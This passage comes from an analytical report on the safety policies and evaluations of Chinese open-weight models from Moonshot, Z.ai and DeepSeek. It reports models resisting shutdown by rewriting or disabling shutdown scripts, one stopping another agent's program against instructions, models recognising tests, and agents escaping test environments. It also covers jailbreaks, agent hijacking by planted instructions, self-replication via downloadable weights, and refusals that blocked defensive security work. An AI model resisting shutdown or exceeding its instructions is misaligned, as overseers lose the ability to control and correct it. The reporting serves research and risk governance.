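| Doing Life | Started inside a small company network with antivirus and other basic protections | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 2 in 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Started outside, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack | 1 in 10 | 0 in 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no deliberately planted route | 0 in 12 | 0 in 12 |

UK AISI judged K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Mythos 5 comparable at hacking, and the differences in the table are too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, so its release gave anyone who downloaded it a hacking ability that Anthropic offers only under restrictions. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, describes Mythos 5 as one of the most tightly controlled American systems.

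Moonshot still met the literal terms of its principle, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into Zero Energy. The result is harder to reconcile with Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models at least three months old, since on these networks K3.1 Pro matched one released more than four months earlier. However, Moonshot may have been comparing exploit development, which UK AISI did not test this time.

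K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. They had turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. A successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in API fees. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten would pay about $140 per success.

As in July, the simulated networks had no active defenders. UK AISI warned that success on the two Doing Life networks did not show that either model could break into a well-defended network. But K3.1 Pro got past the protections on Doing Life, which many small organisations rely on.

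### What would show a real reduction

UK AISI's results do not show whether removing the security data worked, because the institute compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, not with the version Moonshot kept private. With the data left in, K3.1 Pro might have done much better on the networks, or exactly as well. To compare the two versions, an outside tester would need supervised access to both, with the more dangerous one staying on Moonshot's computers.

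A larger benchmark would also help. If the true difference is 9.5 percentage points, a tester would need roughly 100 to 200 tasks to have a good chance of telling it from luck. The tester should also compare the two versions on ordinary programming, because if the released version were worse at both programming and hacking, Moonshot might only have made a slightly weaker model. The removal would be more impressive if hacking ability fell while programming ability stayed the same.

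ExploitBench would help check what has changed since K3, because K3 already has an outside result. If K3.1 Pro still failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, Moonshot's internal scores would look less alarming. If it succeeded on about 20, it would match the average of the strongest US models in July, regardless of what it might have scored with the extra data.

The most important test for an open-weight model is how easily someone can restore a removed ability. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so it removed data only from the later stages of training. This is weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed biology data from the start of a model's training. K3.1 Pro probably retains whatever K3 had already learned about security. An attacker could collect known software flaws, train the model by rewarding it for exploiting them, and perhaps recover the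 missing 9.5 points. Moonshot could run this test itself before a release and report how much computing it took.

Finally, Moonshot would need to decide beforehand how much reduction in hacking ability is enough. A rule that no new model may beat the best downloadable one on Moonshot's internal benchmark would have allowed the released version of K3.1 Pro and blocked the version with the security data. A rule that no new model may be better at hacking than K3 would have blocked both. According to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach abilities like those of today's best closed models in 2027. A developer whose only condition is to stay behind the closed frontier could then publish a model able to break into Zero Energy.

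## Z.ai's GLM: a signed pledge, an outside evaluation and a framework

Z.ai, then named Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Unlike Moonshot, it therefore promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It missed that deadline and kept publishing the weights of its GLM models. In August 2026, it delayed releasing one model's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In November, it published a framework for open-weight releases, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework gives developers detailed advice but does not commit Z.ai to following it.

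### Open releases without a framework

In December 2025, METR still listed Zhipu as one of six signatories without a framework. A month earlier, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers and named frameworks for five, but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Of those three, only Z.ai had signed the Seoul pledge.

Z.ai's models were meanwhile approaching the frontier. *GLM-5* (2026), its technical report, describes that model as comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and as the first open-weight model to score 50 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. The previous version had scored 42. These comparisons make it hard for Z.ai to argue that its models were too far behind the frontier for the Seoul commitments to apply, and every signatory had promised to publish a framework in any case.

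Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai published no safety framework for it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which can be applied to medicine or to weapons. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these fields. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

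Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". For example, if a closed model can complete 60 of 100 harmful tasks but refuses 95 of the 100 regardless of difficulty, an ordinary user would get about three completed tasks from it. A less capable open model that can complete 45 and refuses none would give the same user 45.

The difference shrinks for users who can get around refusals. The Next Web also reported that FAR.AI had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a working jailbreak, a user would get the closed model in the example to complete 60 tasks. But its developer could fix the weakness for everyone, which Z.ai cannot do for copies of GLM-5.2 already downloaded.

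SaferAI tested refusals in the model as Z.ai released it. Skilled attackers could have retrained the model to comply even if it had refused, so the lack of refusals mostly helped people without that skill.

CAISI's findings on safeguards were more mixed. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. But CAISI thought it might be better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The possible resistance to jailbreaks is compatible with SaferAI's result, because such resistance helps only with requests that a model would otherwise refuse.

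Z.ai did not answer questions from TechCrunch, which had reported SaferAI's findings. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends open models by arguing that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that his company had turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in because a commercial model refused to help. Papadatos called Delangue's claim overstated and argued that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, cannot change its defences as quickly as a ransomware gang can change its tactics. The missing refusals that SaferAI criticised were useful to Hugging Face in an emergency, but a closed developer could have met the same need by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version of its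 model.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

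Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives its scores on three hacking tests.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding software flaws | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
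| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 39 | 70 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind them at exploiting flaws. It was also far ahead of existing open models, scoring 22 points higher on ExploitBench than K3, whose weights had been public for less than three weeks. Moonshot could argue that K3.1 Pro added little to existing open models, but Z.ai's own scores make that difficult to argue for GLM-5.3.

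The ExploitGym comparison with K3 is less reliable. Z.ai converted the time limit using each model's typical speed on hosted services, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. So in six hours, GLM-5.3 could generate up to about 2.5 million tokens and K3 about 860,000. Part of GLM-5.3's lead may come from faster servers, and an attacker with no deadline would benefit less from that speed.

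Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Running SaferAI's tasks on GLM-5.3 would show whether its refusals improved on GLM-5.2's, and running them again after fine-tuning would show how much of the improvement remains.

Accounts differ on how restricted the first stage was. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described a limited release to trusted partners, four days after the announcement, while SemiAnalysis (2026) listed Z.ai's API, its subscription for programmers and its coding application as the initial ways to use the model. This matters because security partners gain a head start only if potential attackers do not get access at the same time. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that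 uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, which could help software owners during the delay.

Z.ai published the weights after the delay, and by late 2026 people were downloading them from Hugging Face about 410,000 times a month. The model card includes the hacking scores but no results from the partners' two weeks of safety evaluation. It also does not indicate whether Z.ai changed the model as a result or how the model behaved after hostile fine-tuning. Before it finished the tests, Z.ai had announced when the weights would come out, as Thinking Machines had with Inkling 2 Small.

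*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for hacking. In October, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks, largely because anyone could download and modify it (Newsroom America, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Z.ai's own benchmark results support its claim about the model's ability.

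On 23 November, Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to every subscriber of its coding service. It said that the API would follow after a safety evaluation and that it planned to open the weights "responsibly". Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) gave no date for either step. By leaving the dates open, Z.ai avoided the pressure of a deadline. But subscribers could use the model before the evaluation was complete, so Z.ai was relying on its own service's filters and monitoring.

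### The framework's six stages

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the more general Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July, for models whose weights anyone can download. Many of the general framework's protections assume that the developer can check users' identities, filter their requests and shut the model down. The open-weight version, by five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai, replaces these with measures that work before release or that other organisations can apply afterwards. It covers only models near the current frontier in dangerous fields.

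| Stage | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Work out how publishing the weights could make misuse and accidents more likely |
| Risk thresholds | Decide which outcomes are unacceptable and which warning signs call for more protection |
| Risk analysis | Test what people could do with a modified model, and compare it with existing models |
| Risk evaluation | Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone and decide how to release it |
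| Risk mitigation | Reduce the danger, mainly before anyone can download the model |
| Risk governance | Assign responsibility within the company and among those who host or modify the model |

Tse and colleagues take their thresholds from Framework 2.0. Red lines are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its protections. Framework 2.0 sets red lines for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek drew on these red lines for its own release policy in December.

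### How large the safety margin should be

Tse and colleagues argue that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its weights will be public, because the developer cannot filter or monitor downloaded copies. They use four dimensions to decide how much lower that level should be.

The deployment environment is where people use the model and what oversight applies there. The developer of a hosted model can impose the same rules on every user. But people can put a downloaded model into a hospital system or a private project without telling anyone, so the developer has to plan for settings it can't observe.

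The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues describe four groups of users:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on one machine
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to the developer's

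As with gpt-oss, the first group can simply download versions that a more capable group has altered.

A model's enabling capability is what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning. Z.ai's releases show how this can differ from what the published version can do. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and further post-training of the same base more than doubled the score within two months. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's post-training, but the result suggests that GLM-5.2's weights could be made more capable of hacking than tests of the released model showed.

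Societal resilience is how well people can prevent harm and recover from it, for example by repairing software quickly or screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Shanghai AI Laboratory's earlier *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analysed risks using only the other three dimensions. Adding resilience lets a developer take into account how open weights help defenders. Under the new framework, a release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb.

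This makes the right question clearer but gives no way to calculate the answer. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no units for any of the dimensions. They also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but weights published on Hugging Face reach every country at once. A large bank may be ready for a model that can attack small company networks while a rural hospital is not. If a developer assesses average resilience, it will underestimate the danger to the least protected people.

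### Testing and the three zones

Tse and colleagues are much more definite about testing. They call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release", and want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. They say the tests should also cover other alterations, such as editing the model's internals, merging it with another model or compressing it, and that a developer should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. By this standard, GLM-5.3 needed new tests because of its post-training, and GLM-5.4 needs them because Z.ai changed the architecture.

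Tse and colleagues also base the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one level with them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light measures. This has the same weakness as Moonshot's rule about staying behind closed models, since an open model can now be well below the best closed ones and still be dangerous. They recognise that small risks accumulate over many releases and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically, but this advice is hard to reconcile with light scrutiny for every model that trails the frontier.

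The results place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone retrains the model for harmful purposes. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra protection. The developer should release the model in stages, limit access to vetted users or host it while deciding about the weights.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line. The developer should suspend or postpone the release.

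The yellow zone leaves an important gap, because a staged release can end with a public download, and the extra protection that made the risk tolerable may then stop working. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release method but don't say which zone it was in. If it was yellow on 14 August, Z.ai should have had evidence that it was green, even after hostile retraining, before publishing the weights. More time and better filters on Z.ai's servers would not have been enough to make it green.

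### Measures before and after release

Tse and colleagues rate removing hazardous material from training data as one of the most durable protections available, for the reasons *Deep Ignorance* gives. A developer has to do this before the main training. GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could not have used the August delay to filter the data used to train that base model.

They are less confident about methods applied later. Unlearning, for example, involves training a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed some of the best unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Other researchers have tried to concentrate particular abilities in separate parts of a model so that the developer can leave those parts out of the release, but this has worked only in small models so far.

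After release, much of the work of preventing misuse falls to others. Sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope could check the identity of anyone who downloads sensitive models, and researchers could use hidden marks in the weights to trace an altered copy to its source. The developer can also look for misuse on its own API and use it to infer what people might be doing with downloaded copies. These measures make anonymous misuse harder, but a determined person can remove the marks or get the files elsewhere. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model and uses it to cause harm.

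### What Z.ai has committed to

Nothing in the document is worded as an obligation on Z.ai. Tse and colleagues write what developers "should" do and what they "recommend", and invite others to build on the work. They mention Z.ai's conduct only in the GLM-5.3 example, which describes a past release. Their instruction to suspend a release that crosses a red line is firm, but they do not name anyone at Z.ai who must apply it or promise that the company will publish the assessment.

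The document also doesn't mention the Seoul commitments. It covers many of the same topics, including thresholds, mitigations and reasons to stop a release, but it appeared 21 months after the deadline and does not set out Z.ai's own thresholds. A signatory could meet the pledge by adopting the recommendations as company policy and explaining how it would apply them to its models, but co-writing advice to the field is not enough.

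None of the document's thresholds is numerical, so two developers could both follow its recommendation to set a stricter threshold for open weights and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose both set the yellow line for hosted models at 60% on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%. The model would be below the line if a developer lowered it by five points for open weights, but above it if the developer lowered it by ten.

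Numeric thresholds have problems too. xAI's were weak, and the best benchmark can change within months. Z.ai could still make the advice enforceable for a single release. For GLM-5.4, it could name the tests it will run after hostile fine-tuning and the scores at which it would withhold the weights, then publish the results before releasing them.

### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

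Tse and colleagues deliberately exclude loss of control from the identification stage. They write that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than releasing a closed model, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. But they keep loss of control among the red lines, so a developer following the document should stop a release if the model crosses that line. The developer is not instructed to look for ways that openness might make loss of control more likely.

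There is a reasonable argument for the exclusion. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how the model behaves, and developers of closed models can also lose control of their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in the summer of 2026 in which agents escaped test environments and broke into outside systems. Researchers can study an open model's internals without the developer's permission, which may help them find dangerous tendencies earlier.

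Several of the document's other findings support the opposite conclusion. Tse and colleagues warn that harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training, that community changes can produce unpredictable behaviour, and that nobody can retract a released model. They also discuss models that might hide harmful intentions from whoever monitors them. These findings are all relevant to loss of control. If a hosted model began to resist its operators, the developer could shut down the service, but the developer of an open model would have to persuade everyone who holds a copy to stop running it.

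Publishing the weights also removes an obstacle to self-replication. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights to copy itself elsewhere, but an agent running on GLM-5.3 could download them. It would still need money and a lot of computing power. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote Framework 2.0, tests for this possibility. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses self-replication alongside deception and uncontrolled AI research.

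In its other work, Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tracks loss of control as one of four main dangers, alongside hacking, biological risks and chemical risks (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). In May 2026, its newsletter *AI Safety in China* said the latest results showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control was stagnating.

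The lack of evidence is a weak reason to leave the risk out of an assessment that a developer cannot revise after publication. The developer cannot see what happens to downloaded copies, so little evidence would reach it even if the problem existed. Tse and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for misuse because of the same uncertainty. They could extend this approach to loss of control by having developers test whether a fine-tuned model, running without outside monitoring, deceives its operators, resists shutdown or tries to copy itself.

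## DeepSeek: three tiers that decide whether weights are published

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its main models, and until December 2026 it had no public rule for withholding any of them. On 3 December it released a policy for comparing each new model with existing ones and placing it in one of three tiers. The higher the tier, the more DeepSeek has to establish before it publishes the weights. The policy also covers loss of control, which Z.ai and Concordia AI had left out of their advice to developers on which risks to look for.

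### Early releases and late safety results

DeepSeek announced V3 on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI systems, lists the model's safety policies as "Unknown". In January 2025 the company published the weights of R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and one of the best open models at the time. About a week later, Singer (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Chinese and Western developers were starting to make similar promises. But DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, and it does not appear to have named any safety test that R1 had to pass.

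DeepSeek reported on R1's safety in the journal Nature that September, eight months after publishing the weights. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), it was the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. It ran standard benchmarks and its own tests on R1 and V3, and found open models particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. In the Nature paper, DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe without its service-level controls, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as safer with them. Downloaded copies come without those controls, so the lower rating applies to them.

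CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in the same month. When its testers used a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. These weaknesses matter most among people who use the model unmodified, such as businesses that build agents on it and misusers who lack the skill to retrain it.

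DeepSeek may have known more about the risks than it disclosed. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly assessed the frontier risks of its systems. DeepSeek published neither the results nor the scope of that work. It also disclosed little about its training data. It said V3's data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored it zero on disclosing how it acquired the data.

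The V4 family followed in 2026, with V4 Pro in April, an updated V4 Pro in August and V4.1 Flash in October. In Thinking Machines' comparison of open models, V4 Pro refused less than half as many harmful requests as Inkling.

### Concordia AI tests V4 Pro

In November 2026 DeepSeek supplied much better evidence about one of these models. It had commissioned Concordia AI to test the August version, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms for a paid assessment because they prevent the client from suppressing or softening a bad result, though an assessor may still want to please the client in the hope of more work.

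Concordia AI compared V4 Pro 0813 with its April predecessor, two other open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and one closed model (GPT-5.6 Sol). It concluded that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested.

| Area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Hacking | The model helped users find and exploit flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
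| Biology | It beat human baselines on some tests and may help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | It knew a lot of chemistry, but trailed the best models in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Manipulation | Its covert attempts were easier to spot than its predecessor's, and it avoided harmful persuasion more often, though still less often than other models |
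| Loss of control | It had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period |

The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. A downloaded copy run without added guardrails should show a rate closer to 40%.

Concordia AI advised caution about such results because the model often recognised that it was in a test, particularly on shutdown-resistance benchmarks. This could lower the measured rate of resistance if the model behaves better than it would in ordinary use, or raise it if the model treats the shutdown script as a puzzle it is supposed to solve. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would resist shutdown in a real office, although the drop to 12% is still evidence that the guardrails helped.

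Guardrails also made a large difference to misuse. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised its scores against attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Through a guarded API, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as comparable open models, but without the guardrails it broke safety rules much more often.

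Concordia AI did all this by sending requests to an API and examining the responses. This black-box design works for comparing the same model with and without filters, but it gives less information about what a skilled attacker could do by retraining the weights to remove refusals or add expertise. OpenAI covered that case in its gpt-oss tests by retraining the model.

The assessment also did not cover DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1 Flash, which had come out more than a month earlier. V4.1 Flash outscored the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark.

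### The October study was a different one

Concordia AI's shutdown result is separate from one reported in the press four weeks earlier. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes a study of V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. DeepSeek did not fund that study or give the group special access.

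Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, V4.1 Flash disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

The 39% and the 40% are close, but Concordia AI's 12% shows the effect of guardrails and Fangcun AI's 2% the effect of an added instruction. The second result is more useful to someone with a downloaded copy, because anyone can add an instruction, but DeepSeek's guardrails stay on its servers. Fangcun AI also found that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so its figures need the same caution.

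### What DeepSeek published in December

DeepSeek put the 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy in the transparency section of its website on 3 December. The file was gone a day later, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news article that shows the page before and after. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal. It may have taken the file down to correct it or to reconsider the policy. Until DeepSeek republishes the text or clarifies its status, outsiders cannot be sure which rules are in force.

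In the policy, DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and said it does not regard openness itself as a risk. It argued that publishing weights speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect how models behave and allows organisations to keep their data on their own computers. Defenders can also adapt an open model to their needs and depend less on a single provider.

The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation includes persuading or deceiving large populations and swaying people who make very important decisions. DeepSeek defines loss of control broadly, as a situation in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists self-replication, deception, resistance to changed goals and the pursuit of power among the behaviours it includes. V4 Pro's rewriting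 of shutdown scripts would clearly fall into this category.

For each area, DeepSeek will ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) illustrates the difference between the first two questions with the example that a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. A lack of harmful tendencies is less reassuring when weights can be downloaded, because people can retrain the model to change its inclinations. A model capable of helping with an attack therefore remains a misuse risk even if it would normally decline.

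DeepSeek will assess its hosted service and its weights separately, and approval for one does not apply to the other. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model without service-level guardrails. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that this reflects how downstream users could run the model. Testing this way is a clear improvement on rules such as xAI's from 2025, which set a limit for the deployed system with its filters on.

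But turning off the filters leaves the model's trained-in refusals in place. Published accounts of the policy do not mention a requirement for worst-case fine-tuning, which Z.ai and Concordia AI consider necessary before an open release.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek chooses a tier by comparing the candidate model with models that anyone can download and with the leading models that developers offer only through controlled access. It compares them separately in each risk area, not by overall ranking, because a model that is mediocre in general may still be unusually good at hacking.

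| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Complete the ordinary evaluation, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Also carry out a red-line analysis, apply mitigations strictly, consider a staged release and obtain approval from the ethics committee |
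| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | Also establish, and record internally, an adequate safety margin below the red lines |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model falls under the L3 restriction if it reaches the frontier in any one area. A model rated L1 in three areas and L3 in biology would therefore face the strictest rules.

DeepSeek's red-line analysis draws on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0. It covers the deployment environment, the threat source and the model's enabling capability, but not societal resilience, which Z.ai's framework for open weights also covers. Elsewhere in its policy, DeepSeek does weigh the benefits to defenders.

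At L2, DeepSeek must prefer mitigations that still work after publication, which favours removing hazardous training data over adding filters. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company promises to check the sources of its training data, filter the text strictly and train the model further to make it safer. These commitments are too general to show whether DeepSeek removes whole fields of dangerous knowledge, the approach that worked in *Deep Ignorance*.

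DeepSeek also says that its licences and terms of use will cover the harms it has identified. It publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not ban any particular use, so it would have to change the licence or attach separate terms to cover those harms.

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists pausing, switching to another version of the model and removing dangerous abilities among the company's options. Moonshot had tried removing dangerous abilities from K3.1 Pro, but the measured effect was small.

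### A worked example

In July 2026, British and American government testers ran the open-weight model Kimi K3 through a simulated network attack. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the strongest American closed models completed 28.5. To see how the tiers could work, suppose DeepSeek used these figures as its two reference levels for hacking and had three candidate models.

| Candidate's average | Comparison | Tier |
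|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | Below 17 | L1 |
| 22 steps | At least 17, below 28.5 | L2 |
| 29 steps | At least 28.5 | L3 |

DeepSeek could publish the first candidate after its ordinary evaluation. Before publishing the second, it would have to carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. The third would stay on DeepSeek's servers unless the company could establish and record an adequate safety margin.

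This example is only illustrative, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not set numerical limits. A real assessment would probably combine several hacking tests, and the choice of tests could change the tier. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's already available V4.1 Flash on Moonshot's own exploit benchmark, so it would have been in L1 by that test. But it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, so it would be in L3 by that test if Mythos 5 were one of the frontier reference models. DeepSeek's experts would have to decide how to weigh the two results.

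If DeepSeek also gives the reference model better tools and more attempts than its own candidate, the candidate will look relatively weak and may land in a lower tier. OpenAI avoided this bias with gpt-oss by fine-tuning its own model but not its rivals' models. Because an L1 rating saves DeepSeek time and spares it a committee decision, it should at least test both models the same way.

### Can risk rise without anyone leaving L1?

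Suppose DeepSeek publishes the 22-step candidate. The strongest downloadable model now averages 22 steps, so this becomes the new boundary between L1 and L2. The next candidate averages 21 steps, so it is L1 and needs neither a red-line analysis nor committee approval. It would have needed both a week earlier, even though its ability to attack a network is the same.

The L3 boundary can move too. If new closed models complete 31 steps on average, a candidate at 29 drops from L3 to L2. If another developer then publishes the weights of a model that completes 30, the same candidate drops to L1. A model that DeepSeek would once have withheld by default could therefore qualify for an ordinary release without becoming any safer.

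DeepSeek can defend the lower scrutiny of L1 models on marginal-risk grounds, because by definition they cannot raise the highest level of ability available for download. Before raising that level with an L2 or L3 release, DeepSeek must compare the new model with red lines that do not depend on what others have published.

That is a substantial answer for DeepSeek's own releases, but it doesn't cover releases by other companies. DeepSeek uses the strongest downloadable model as its reference even if that model's developer never checked it against a red line. If a rival published a 26-step model without any safety tests, DeepSeek could treat a 25-step model as L1 and skip the red-line analysis. Both companies would then have published models well above the July level without asking whether that much ability was acceptable.

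The EU Code of Practice handles this better because it restricts which models can serve as a safe reference. DeepSeek could adopt a similar condition by using only models that have passed a red-line analysis as references for L1.

A new model that is less capable than existing ones can also add risk if it is cheaper to run, easier to modify or less likely to refuse, and a comparison of ability misses this. For example, if the new model completes 21 steps on one processor, while the existing model completes 22 but needs 64 processors, many more people can use the new one. Concordia AI similarly warned about V4 Pro that lower dangerous capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use.

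In June, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese AI systems should be judged by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are (CNAS, 2026). Its concern was the danger to the United States, but the argument applies to any developer's release rule. A hospital with unpatched computers needs to know whether a model can break into them, and it is no safer because another model already could.

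DeepSeek's policy partly adopts this absolute approach. When the company estimates a risk, it will record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the marginal contribution of the release, and the cumulative contribution. The cumulative contribution is included to catch risk that builds up through a series of small increases.

Suppose three releases in a row raise the best downloadable score from its July level of 17 to 22, then 26, then 30. Each marginal increase is only 4 or 5 steps, and none looks dramatic, but the cumulative increase since July is 13. If DeepSeek keeps July as its starting point, the growth in danger will be clear from the record.

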